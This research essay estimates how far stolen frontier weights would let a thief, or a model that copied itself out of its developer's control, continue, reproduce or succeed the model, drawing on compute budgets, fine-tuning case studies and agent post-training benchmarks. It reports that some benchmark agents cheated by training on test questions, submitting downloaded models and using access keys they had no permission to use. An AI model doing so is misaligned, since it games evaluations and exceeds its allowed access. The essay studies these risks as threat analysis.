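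Leading developers must divide their chips in the same way, but they have far more of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, and Anthropic 1.19 million. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the growth of AI, infers these numbers from power capacity, financial filings and other indirect evidence. Its range for OpenAI is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

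### A budget for 10,000 chips

A thief with 10,000 chips of the H100 class would have less than 1% of what OpenAI had. What he could do with them depends on a few assumptions:

- Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, so all of them together can perform 10¹⁹.
- The stolen model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token. At 2 FLOP per weight, a token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
- Running the model gets 10% of the chips' top speed, because producing text one token at a time leaves them waiting for memory. Training gets 40%.
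- Each copy produces 50 tokens a second, or roughly 37 words.
- The training run he wants to repeat took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- No chip breaks down, and all of them do the same job at once.

If every chip runs the model, the thief gets

10¹⁹ × 10% ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 million tokens a second, or 100,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

If every chip trains, repeating the run takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁹ × 40%) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

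| | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | OpenAI's capacity, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, if every chip runs the model | 100,000 | 1 million | 17 million |
| Time to repeat the run, if every chip trains | 4 years | 5 months | 8 days |

If the thief uses all 10,000 chips to run copies of the model, the copies can do the work of an enormous engineering department, but they have no chips left to test their ideas. If he splits the chips evenly between running copies and training, he can run 50,000 copies, and a training run takes eight years.

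Both results are generous, because copies can share one set of weights but each needs its own memory for the text it is working on. If the model has a trillion weights in total, at one byte each, 20 chips can hold one set with 600 gigabytes to spare. The 10,000 chips then hold 500 sets, each serving 200 copies with 3 gigabytes per copy. A long engineering job may well need more memory than that, which would mean fewer copies.

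The 40% for training is also optimistic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for the pre-training runs of two Chinese developers, whose H800 chips calculate as fast as H100s but have slower memory and connections. At those rates, the four years would become about 4.5 to 10.5 years.

### How large the largest runs are

The figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is an estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. A larger run could go unrecognized, because developers often disclose too little for a direct estimate, and Epoch AI then has to infer training compute from a model's benchmark scores. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so some developer has very probably passed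 Grok 4.

Outsiders have guessed at the size of newer training runs. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos, based on the company's total chip supply. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and about 1.3 trillion active weights for a leading model of 2026. If Nesov is right, a thief who stole such a model could run only about 7,700 copies on 10,000 chips, and repeating its training would take ten years on those chips, or one year on 100,000.

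A four-year run would not be worth starting. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of chips, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would overtake one who started earlier. In nine months, the thief's 10,000 chips could complete about a fifth of Grok 4's training run.

### The experiments before the run

The budget so far covers only the final training run. Denain and Wu compared what three developers spent on final training runs with their total spending on R&D compute. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

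Spending on chips is roughly proportional to chip time. If a thief had to explore as much as OpenAI did in 2024, he would need about ten times as long as the final run takes, or four years even with 100,000 chips. At MiniMax's ratio, he would need about 21 months.

A thief with the recipe should be able to skip much of this, and a company that follows the leaders should be able to skip some of it. There is little evidence that followers do so. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with copying what works, but Z.ai also follows the leaders and its share is close to OpenAI's. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would fall to roughly 12% as well, though Denain and Wu think that figure is too low because they could not also subtract the research behind those models.

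A thief who has the recipe still has to test each new idea. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past advances, ran some small tests, and found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply scale them up from small versions. If that still holds, 100,000 copies of the model with few chips for experiments would produce many ideas but have little way to tell which ones work, unless their labour can replace the experiments, which economists dispute.

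### Training the stolen model further

The thief has no reason to repeat the large training run, though, because he already has the resulting model and can continue from there. The same 10,000 chips could train it on another 100 billion tokens in about four hours. Practice on graded tasks would take much longer but is still feasible. In a month, the chips could generate 13 trillion tokens, enough for 130 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each, and training on all of those attempts would take about another three weeks. The thief would run out of good tasks and graders long before he ran out of compute.

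OpenAI has taken this route. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, it got a better model in 2025 by doing more post-training on a smaller model instead of making the pre-training run larger. Nesov guesses that OpenAI built GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.1 on the same pre-training run. If so, about a year and a half of progress came from further training on that base, and a thief who had taken GPT-4o's weights would have had the starting point for all of it.

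The thief would not have had the research behind the model. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are counted. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once the company had learned to use more post-training well. A small final run is therefore weak evidence that the whole project took little compute. But it does show that a thief could improve a stolen model a good deal without the chips for a new pre-training run, provided he had good tasks and knew how to use them.

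### Doing the same with less compute each year

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less training compute, so the four years will shrink even if the thief never buys another chip. The pace is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the yearly reduction in required compute at a factor of two to six, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three to sixty. RAND's figure, a halving every eight months, equals a factor of about 2.8 a year.

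Anson Ho collected the main estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. They include a 2024 study he wrote with colleagues, a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. It identifies the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute and measures how quickly that compute requirement falls. The figure of 60 is a weighted average across levels, and Ho lists a median of 16 for the same work. The last column below shows how long the 10,000 chips would take to train a model that matches the stolen one from scratch, starting a year from now.

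| Estimate | Yearly saving | Range | Run on 10,000 chips, a year from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 16 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× | 16 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× | 8 months |
| Ho's own best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 5 months |
| MIRI, median | 16× | | 3 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | | 24 days |

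Limited compute would delay a thief by years if the low estimates are right, but by only a few months if the high ones are. *The Closing Window* warns that a dangerous model could eventually be trained on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

Ho doesn't trust any of these numbers very much. Developers rarely publish their training compute, tests become too easy to track progress for long, and a few odd data points can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million. Some of the statistical models also assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make one of Ho's estimates nine times smaller. Comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's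 much later gpt-oss-20b requires less statistical modelling. The newer model does far better on a test of general knowledge after about the same amount of training compute, which suggests that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to five each year.

A thief might not get the whole saving. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measures (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older design to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more in larger training runs. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the best new methods behave the same way, a developer with many chips gains more from them than a thief with few. However, the largest experiments used only 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the main result extrapolates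 from there to runs 100,000 times as large.

Better data may explain much of the rest, and a thief could use the stolen model to generate it. Ho mentions DistilBERT, a small model from an early test of distillation, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability for 3% of the compute. A thief would have a leading model as the teacher, and a new model could learn from it as well as from raw text, so reproduction could take much less compute than the budget implies. Distillation helps less with succession, because it mostly passes on what the teacher can already do.

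A developer's stock of chips can also grow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips between customers, capability research and safety research while its total stock quadruples every year. If the laboratory starts a year late, it can repeat its original path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, because its stock is four times as large. If a thief's 10,000 chips multiplied at that pace from the first day of training, the four-year run would take about 16 months. That growth is doubtful, because the thief may have trouble buying chips at all.

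Running copies is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because of competition and better hardware.

Leading developers also use the better methods that produce these savings, and their training runs grow fivefold a year. A thief with a fixed number of chips can therefore expect to match the stolen model with less and less compute while falling further behind the newest models.

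### Laboratories with a tenth of the compute

The nearest thing to a test of this view is how well companies with far less compute than the leaders keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, examines whether a company can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined.

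One way would be to invent better methods faster than the leaders do. But leading companies can run more experiments and pay more for talent, and most of the biggest ideas, including reasoning models, came from them. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to use compute more efficiently, and DeepSeek has developed several clever techniques, but Ho expects innovation to favour the leaders, if it favours anyone.

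Copying the leaders' methods works better. Several rivals had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model. Ho compares an estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek's R1 with a speculative figure ten times as high for o1. Still, a follower has to work out what the leader did and then spend perhaps three months on a training run, while the leader keeps advancing. Leaders can also copy followers, most easily when the followers publish their weights.

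Distillation gives the largest saving that leaders do not share equally. Ho thinks the patchy evidence weakly suggests a gain of several times across a broad range of abilities, and much more on narrow ones. Distillation also takes surprisingly little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens, which the thief's 10,000 chips could generate in 13 minutes. But scores fall as the student model shrinks. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while a student with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Models also seem to need large-scale training on graded tasks to reason well across many kinds of work, and distillation can't fully replace that.

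Ho concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't catch up completely, though distillation may narrow the gap severalfold. He admits the evidence is limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough.

A thief would have some advantages over these companies, which can learn only from the text produced by models that the leaders sell. He could take a model that its developer had kept for itself, run it as much as his chips allowed, and train on its full probabilities for every token. But he would probably have a larger gap to close. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 17 times as much compute as a thief with 100,000 chips, and 174 times as much as one with 10,000. If distillation and copying together cut the compute he needed by a factor of five, he would still need three or four times as much as he had in the first case and 35 times as much in the second. Ho also expects leading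 companies to speed up their own research by running more copies of their best models, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

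## What outsiders have built from weights they were given

People who download open-weight models are in much the same position as a thief with a stolen model, with the weights but usually not the rest of the pipeline. Their work is the closest thing to a real test of how useful the weights are on their own.

What outsiders have built from published weights is an imperfect test of what a thief could do with stolen ones. Developers who publish a model normally supply its architecture and working code, which a thief might have to reconstruct. The best open models are also weaker than the closed ones a thief would want.

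### Thomson

The best-documented case comes from Thomson Reuters, the news company and legal publisher. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the publisher turned Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, into a model for lawyers, tax advisers and journalists. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them for each token.

They began by changing the model's values. They suppressed a pattern in its internal calculations that was associated with unwanted behaviour, then trained the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that better fitted a published set of principles. This took only 210 chip-hours, or about $1,000 at the price their cost figures imply. They called the resulting model Snowdon.

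In the longer stages that followed, 128 of Nvidia's B200 chips first spent about twelve days training the model to predict the next token in text that the team had filtered and rephrased. The model then trained for sixteen hours on pairs of answers. Finally, it spent more than eight days on graded tasks, including legal research assignments in which it had to find documents and cite them correctly. For this last stage, more than 200 chips trained the model while 32 others ran AI models that scored the answers.

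Chen and colleagues put the total at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. This assumes that the chips ran at up to 85% of their top speed, which is very high. At a flat 30%, the total would be less than half as large. The thief with 10,000 H100s in the earlier budget could do the full 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP in about 32 hours.

The table compares the model at each stage with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Scores are percentages.

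| Test | Qwen3.5-397B (start) | Snowdon (new values) | Thomson (finished) | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 categories | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 | 75.7 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 | 33.5 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 73.5 |
| Long legal assignments | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 | 83.7 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 66.8 |

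Thomson's average score was higher than those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, and one point below that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues consider the starting model roughly as good as the best models of November 2025. Sonnet 5 came out in June 2026, so they claim to have covered up to seven months of progress by the richest companies.

That claim depends a good deal on the choice of tests. Political neutrality accounts for more than a third of the rise in the average. Without that test, the gain shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.7, and Thomson scores 77.7 against 77.6 for Kimi K3, which anyone can download. Much of the improvement in neutrality and on long documents also came from the $1,000 first step. Such large gains from so little training suggest that Qwen already had the ability and that its behaviour was interfering with it. The improvement on long legal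 assignments is more impressive, because the first step made the model worse at them and the later training more than reversed the loss.

The most important row for bootstrapping is coding, where the model got slightly worse. Chen and colleagues deliberately didn't target coding, so this doesn't show that outsiders can't improve it. But a thief who wants copies of a model to rebuild a pipeline needs them to be good at software, and Thomson offers no evidence that further training by outsiders would improve their coding.

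One technical result suggests that a thief could add knowledge to a stolen model without having a version saved before post-training. Outsiders usually start from such a version, which may not be in a stolen file. Chen and colleagues instead did their twelve days of next-token training on the finished model, and it lost little of its existing ability. They monitored this throughout with a set of tests that took little compute and covered skills they weren't trying to change.

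### What the project cost

The final training run for Thomson cost under $450,000, while the whole project cost about $40 million. Most of that money went on research, infrastructure and experiments that Chen and colleagues expect to reuse. That spending covered a period much longer than the three months they worked with Qwen3.5. Up to three dozen engineers and scientists took part, and they used at most 368 chips at a time. Legal and tax experts helped write more than 11,000 test items, and the company supplied licensed databases that aren't on the open web.

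The comparison between $450,000 and $40 million is useful because few developers publish both figures. It supports the view that most of the work behind a model isn't visible in the finished model, even when someone else did the pre-training. A second team wouldn't necessarily have to spend $40 million, since much of this team's effort went into working out a procedure that it has now described in detail.

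### Other models built on published weights

The same team also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, using about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Its average score rose from 71.7 to 74.6, but its coding score fell from 39.8 to 37.4. The procedure has therefore worked on more than one model, though less well on the smaller one, and only when its designers ran it.

A different group built Open-Reasoner-Zero, one of the models from which Barbero and colleagues extracted graded problems. The group started with a version of Qwen 2.5 that had no post-training and trained it to solve mathematics and reasoning problems with known answers. They supplied the problems, scoring method and training code, and published their data. DeepSeek also built the small versions of R1 from other companies' published models, in the Qwen and Llama families, but it was a leading developer and could train them on the outputs of a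 much stronger model.

All of these projects are examples of continuation, and none of the teams tested reproduction or succession. Chen and colleagues argue that the distinction fades with time, because a builder who trains each new model from his own previous one will hardly depend on the original after a few rounds. But they have completed only one round, and they accept that the architecture is hard to change late in training. A thief who followed this route might keep improving his model for a long time, but he would be stuck with the size and design that its developer chose.

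### Working backwards from weights to data

Outsiders could escape some of these limits if they could recover the original training data. Barbero and colleagues have made the most successful attempt so far, by extracting post-training examples. They drew a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and looked for the closest match to each in the real training set. Almost none matched word for word, because trivial differences, such as new answer options in a multiple-choice question, spoil a match. Their better method of counting, which compares meaning instead of wording, found at least ten times as many matches. The higher count is the relevant one for a thief, since a question with different options is about as useful for training as the original.

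The model repeated some examples much more readily than others. It was more likely to repeat an example if similar text had appeared earlier in its training, or if the data held several versions of the same problem. By the same logic, a thief would find it hardest to recover the unusual examples that the developer wrote from scratch, which are probably the most valuable.

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) try to recover the proportions of different kinds of data used in a model's further training. They start with the weights from before and after that training, and blend the two in fifteen steps to approximate the path the training took. At each step, they calculate how training on sample texts of each kind would move the weights. If sports stories push the weights towards the finished model more strongly than business stories do, the training data probably contained more sports.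 The researchers train a small network to convert the strength of these pushes into proportions, using other models that they trained on known mixtures.

On BERT, an older language model, the estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per category. On GPT-2 Small, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, they were off by 10.4 points, while guessing equal shares would have been off by 15.4. Both models have little more than 100 million weights, and each training set held just 5,000 examples. Huang and colleagues also took their sample texts from the same collection as the training data, but a thief wouldn't know which collection to use.

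Morris and colleagues searched public text for documents that could stand in for the missing data, and tested somewhat larger models, with up to 3 billion weights. When the original data was ordinary web text, training on the substitutes closed about three quarters of the gap in text prediction between a model trained on random documents and one trained on the real data. The substitutes worked less well for teaching a model to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. A model trained on them reached 60% accuracy, compared with 40% for random documents and 88% for the real data. This makes sense because a search of public text works best when the missing data resembles public text.

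Outsiders might be able to extract more training data from a frontier model than from these small ones. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had memorised little of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word when given only its opening words. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compares three sizes of Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion weights, and finds that more text can generally be extracted from the larger models.

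This may not carry over well to a developer's secret data. A famous novel probably appears in the training text many times, whole or in quotations. Cooper and colleagues also had the books, so they could prompt the model with a real passage and check its continuation against the text. A thief looking for an unpublished dataset would not know how it starts or whether the model had continued it correctly.

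People can also overestimate what the weights reveal. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that an AI model asked to inspect another model's weights may name the right training dataset simply because it knows which public datasets are popular. A correct guess is no evidence that it understood the weights, and guessing this way would fail on a dataset unknown outside the company.

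### Building from outputs alone

Some outsiders have made considerable progress without any weights by distilling closed models. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic has also attributed about 28.8 million queries to accounts linked to Alibaba.

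The American government has taken up these accusations. In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies believe that distillation narrowed the gap with American models and cut the companies' research and computing costs, and that the Chinese government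 probably knew about it.

The companies have said little in public. DeepSeek's best-known answer predates the advisory and concerns only its V3 model. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on material collected from the web and had not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI's models, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. The web pages it collected could still have contained such text. Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond when reporters asked about a State Department cable that made similar accusations.

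Anthropic and OpenAI could see the traffic, and their counts of accounts and queries are specific enough to take seriously, although both companies compete with the firms they accuse. The claim that distillation is the core of those firms' strategy is harder to assess, because a count of queries shows that someone collected a lot of text, but not how much training on it improved a model. Ho's estimate of what distillation saves also rests on patchy evidence.

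Even so, the numbers give some idea of what weights would add. If each of the 28.8 million queries returned 1,000 tokens, Alibaba would have collected about 29 billion tokens, seven times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into its small models. The thief with 10,000 chips could generate that much in about an hour and a half, without having to disguise accounts or risk being cut off. For a model already on sale, having the weights is mostly a convenience, because a determined company can apparently get millions of answers without them.

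The accusations also matter for Thomson, because Chen and colleagues started from a model made by Alibaba. If the agencies are right, some of that model's abilities may have come from American closed models. Chen and colleagues say they did no large-scale distillation themselves, but they may have benefited from someone else's.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. That lag is roughly how long a thief's advantage would last if he stole a model already on sale and only used it, since after that everyone else could download something as good. It doesn't measure what people can do with published weights, because the developers of the leading open models have their own pipelines and train from scratch.

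The lag might grow. If distillation is as important to the Chinese developers as the agencies believe, open models keep up partly because the leaders sell access to their own models. If the leaders found a way to stop distillation, open models would probably fall further behind, and stolen weights would be worth more. The four-month figure also excludes any model that a leader keeps for its own use, so it understates the gap in the case that Banerjee and *AI 2027* present as most worrying.

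### Whether the weights were enough

Outsiders need more than the weights to build models like these. Every builder also had people who knew how to train models, as well as chips, data and a way to score the results. Teams that fail seldom write long reports about it, so the published cases probably make the work look easier than it is.

Any state that could steal a leading model could easily get three dozen engineers and 368 chips, and could repeat most of what Thomson Reuters did. A criminal group, or a model that had copied itself out of its developer's control, would find it much harder because it would need the stolen model to do the engineers' work, which people did in the cases above.

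## Whether AI systems can rebuild a training pipeline today

Several groups have given the engineers' part of the work to AI models. The model works as an agent, with software that lets it write and run programs, read the results and choose its next step, for hours or days without human involvement. Almost all the public experiments cover post-training, so the agent starts from a base model, which has been through pre-training only. The experiments differ mainly in size and how much people set up beforehand.

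### One chip and ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave agents a small version of the job. For each task, an agent got a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one H100, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one test. It got no training data, starter code or advice. Each agent had 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models with seven tests. The tests covered mathematics, science, coding, health advice, creative writing and function calling (writing correctly formed requests to other software).

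The overall score is a weighted average, in which the weight of each test is proportional to

1 ÷ (score of the developers' own post-trained models − score of the base models).

Tests on which the developers' versions improved little over the base models therefore get more weight. The base models score 7.5% on this scale, and the developers' versions score 51.1%. The best agent in the original study, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%.

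That gain is smaller than it seems, because base models often fail these tests by not answering in the required form. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, scored 8.5% on a science test where guessing would get 25%. When Rank and colleagues put a few solved examples in the prompt, the base models scored 18.1% without any training. After ten hours of work by Opus 4.6, the models scored about five points higher than that.

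In one logged run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, better at writing short programs. It collected about 203,000 training examples, wrote a filter to keep out the test questions, and started a training run that was only 38% complete after nearly six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a run, but the trained model wouldn't load because a settings file was missing. The agent found the file online and used its last 48 minutes for another run. Gemma's score on the test rose from zero to 37.3%, and the agent itself cost $4.62 to run. An experienced engineer would have estimated how long the first run would take before starting it, but the agent recovered without help.

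Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a finished model they had downloaded, or using access keys they found to generate training data with a model they had no permission to use. A separate AI model checks for cheating, and any run it catches gets the base model's score. A thief would hardly mind an agent using somebody else's finished model, but if it trained on the test, he could not tell whether his new model was any good.

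Agents can already do better than a model's developers on a narrow target. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent, unlike Google, didn't have to keep the model good at everything else.

### How fast the scores have risen

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9% on *PostTrainBench*, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. A later version of *PostTrainBench*, for the machine-learning conference ICML, reported a top score of 27.9%. By late 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) listed 32.9% for Opus 4.8 and 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The organisers tightened the rules against cheating during this period, but GPT-5.4 scored about the same before and after the change (20.2% and 19.0%), so the rise is probably real.

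Organising the agents' work better also improves results. *TrainExplorer* compiled a library of findings from more than 300 research papers and had agents use it to list possible training methods. The agents then changed only one part of the procedure at a time, so they could tell what had caused a change in the score. With GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, this raised the score from 31.7% to 39.0%. In a smaller trial with one base model, leaving out the library lowered the score by about five points, and leaving out the one-change rule lowered it by three and a half. People designed this way of working, but they have published it, so a thief could copy it.

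A model can also learn the job from examples. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents search recent papers and a public collection of tests for datasets that could serve as practice tasks. The agents found the data, installed the software and checked that the scoring worked. Of 547 candidates, 281 became usable tasks. Stronger models then attempted the tasks, and Gao and colleagues kept 324 work sessions in which the agent had followed good practice and improved the model it was training.

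They used these sessions to train Qwen3.6-35B, a model small enough to run on a single chip. Its score on Rank and colleagues' test rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8% under the same conditions. It completed at least one training run in 15 of its 28 jobs before this training, and in all 28 afterwards. Gao and colleagues made the test somewhat easier by downloading useful datasets in advance, including ones that other agents had chosen in published runs. The model stayed weak at competition mathematics because the stronger models had seldom succeeded there, leaving few sessions to learn from.

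A few hundred good examples can apparently correct much of a capable model's weakness at AI research, which is useful to anyone who holds such a model. But bootstrapping requires a model to train its own successor, and Gao and colleagues point out that their model improved smaller models and never trained a successor.

### Four agents and a general-purpose model

The experiments so far trained each model for a single test. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train one model to do well on six tasks. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 worked as a team for 104 hours, each with eight H100-class chips. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights, and were told only to raise its average score on the six tasks as far as possible. They could use public data, problems they made up, and the outputs of models they had trained, but could not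 use any other model as a teacher.

After the campaign, Zhou and colleagues tested the result on a second set of tasks that they had kept hidden from the agents. These tasks measured the same six abilities with different questions. The table gives the held-out scores in per cent, next to those of two models that Alibaba made from Qwen3-4B. The instruct model usually answers directly, while the reasoning model first works through a problem in writing.

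| Held-out task | Base model | Agents' model | Alibaba's instruct model | Alibaba's reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.3 | 33.3 | 42.5 | 60.5 |
| Logic puzzles | 10.3 | 62.5 | 77.7 | 92.0 |
| Coding | 14.7 | 37.9 | 33.6 | 55.1 |
| Knowledge | 12.7 | 43.3 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions | 13.0 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 46.5 |
| Multi-step action | 0.0 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 74.1 |
| Average | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 63.0 |
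| Average on the tasks the agents could see | 15.9 | 67.3 | 66.5 | 80.5 |

The agents' model matched the instruct model on average and fell well short of the reasoning model. These scores come from a second round of measurement that allowed longer answers, in which the agents' model was slightly ahead of the instruct model. Under the limits used during the campaign, it was slightly behind (46.7% against 48.0% on the held-out tasks). Both differences are within the margin of error. The agents' model is clearly worse at mathematics and logic, and makes up for this mostly with a higher score on multi-step action. Without that task, it would average 42.9% on the held-out set, against 44.1% for the instruct model.

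### How the agents did it

The agents began by training the base model on several hundred thousand worked answers, most of them from one public collection. The best of these intermediate models scored 49.7% on the tasks the agents could see. One agent then looked through its model's failures and found that in many answers the model had got stuck repeating itself. This happened when the software always chose the most probable next token, as it did in the evaluation on five of the six tasks.

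Practice on graded tasks didn't fix the fault. The software chose tokens partly at random during practice, and these answers seldom got stuck, so the training had little to correct. The agent rewrote the training program to choose the most probable token in a quarter of the attempts. Answers that got stuck now received a grade of zero, and the model learned to avoid them. The model's score rose to 57.3%, and the other three agents copied the change within hours.

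The team also averaged the weights of its models, a known technique that often produces a better model than any of the originals. This and further practice brought the score to 65.5%. Finally, the agents had the combined model answer training questions several times, kept the shortest correct answer to each, and trained it on those answers, which added about half a point.

Tracing the repeated answers to a mismatch between practice and evaluation took diagnostic work, even though every method here was already known, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Much of the work of rebuilding a pipeline would consist of finding faults like this one. The agents were worse at choosing what to try. All four picked the same public collection within the first hour, and none ran a controlled comparison with another collection. They often checked the format and difficulty of their data but rarely whether its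 answers were correct. The score reached 60% within the first day and rose by only about seven points over the next three days.

### What it cost, and what people supplied

The campaign used 3,086 chip-hours, equivalent to about 19 minutes of computing for the thief with 10,000 chips in the earlier budget. At rental prices the chips cost about $10,800, while running the four agents cost $1,074, so labour was only about a tenth of the total even with a model this small. The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for training runs and evaluations to finish.

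The comparison leaves out pre-training, which Alibaba had already done. By the rule of thumb used earlier, pre-training a model of this size on 10 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 170,000 chip-hours on H100s. That is more than fifty times what the agents used.

People had also prepared a lot for the agents. They wrote starter programs for the main training methods, which would have scored 36.4% if run unchanged, against 16.1% for the base model. About two fifths of the total gain on the visible tasks was therefore available before the agents did any research. People also assembled a pool of 447 public datasets free of test questions, built a tamper-proof evaluator, and wrote software that ran the jobs and recovered from faults. When the hosting platform took back three of the four machines during the run, that software moved the work to new ones.

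Zhou and colleagues had improved these tools between earlier campaigns by reading the agents' work and looking for whatever slowed them down. The point of the system, in their view, is that current models are good enough to do the research once somebody has removed the routine obstacles. A thief would have to remove those obstacles or have the stolen model do it, and this experiment offers no evidence on how well the model would do that.

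The agents also needed a reminder to cooperate. For almost sixteen hours they read each other's files but shared no models. An operator then told them that only the team's best model would count, and the first agent fetched a teammate's model 56 seconds later. After hour 21, every new best score came from a model that combined several agents' work.

Only one such campaign has been run, with one base model and four copies of the same agent. The public data also contained many answers that its publishers had generated with stronger models, so the ban on teacher models did not rule out indirect help from them. But a thief could use the same data, and would also have the stolen model as a stronger teacher.

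### A larger model over several weeks

Each attempt on a model with 4 billion weights takes little compute, so many are possible. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes a system that tried the same kind of work on a model with 30 billion weights. The team entered it in a public Nvidia contest to improve one of the company's Nemotron models at logic puzzles. On 1 June 2026 it stood eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, with a score of 0.86 against the leader's 0.87.

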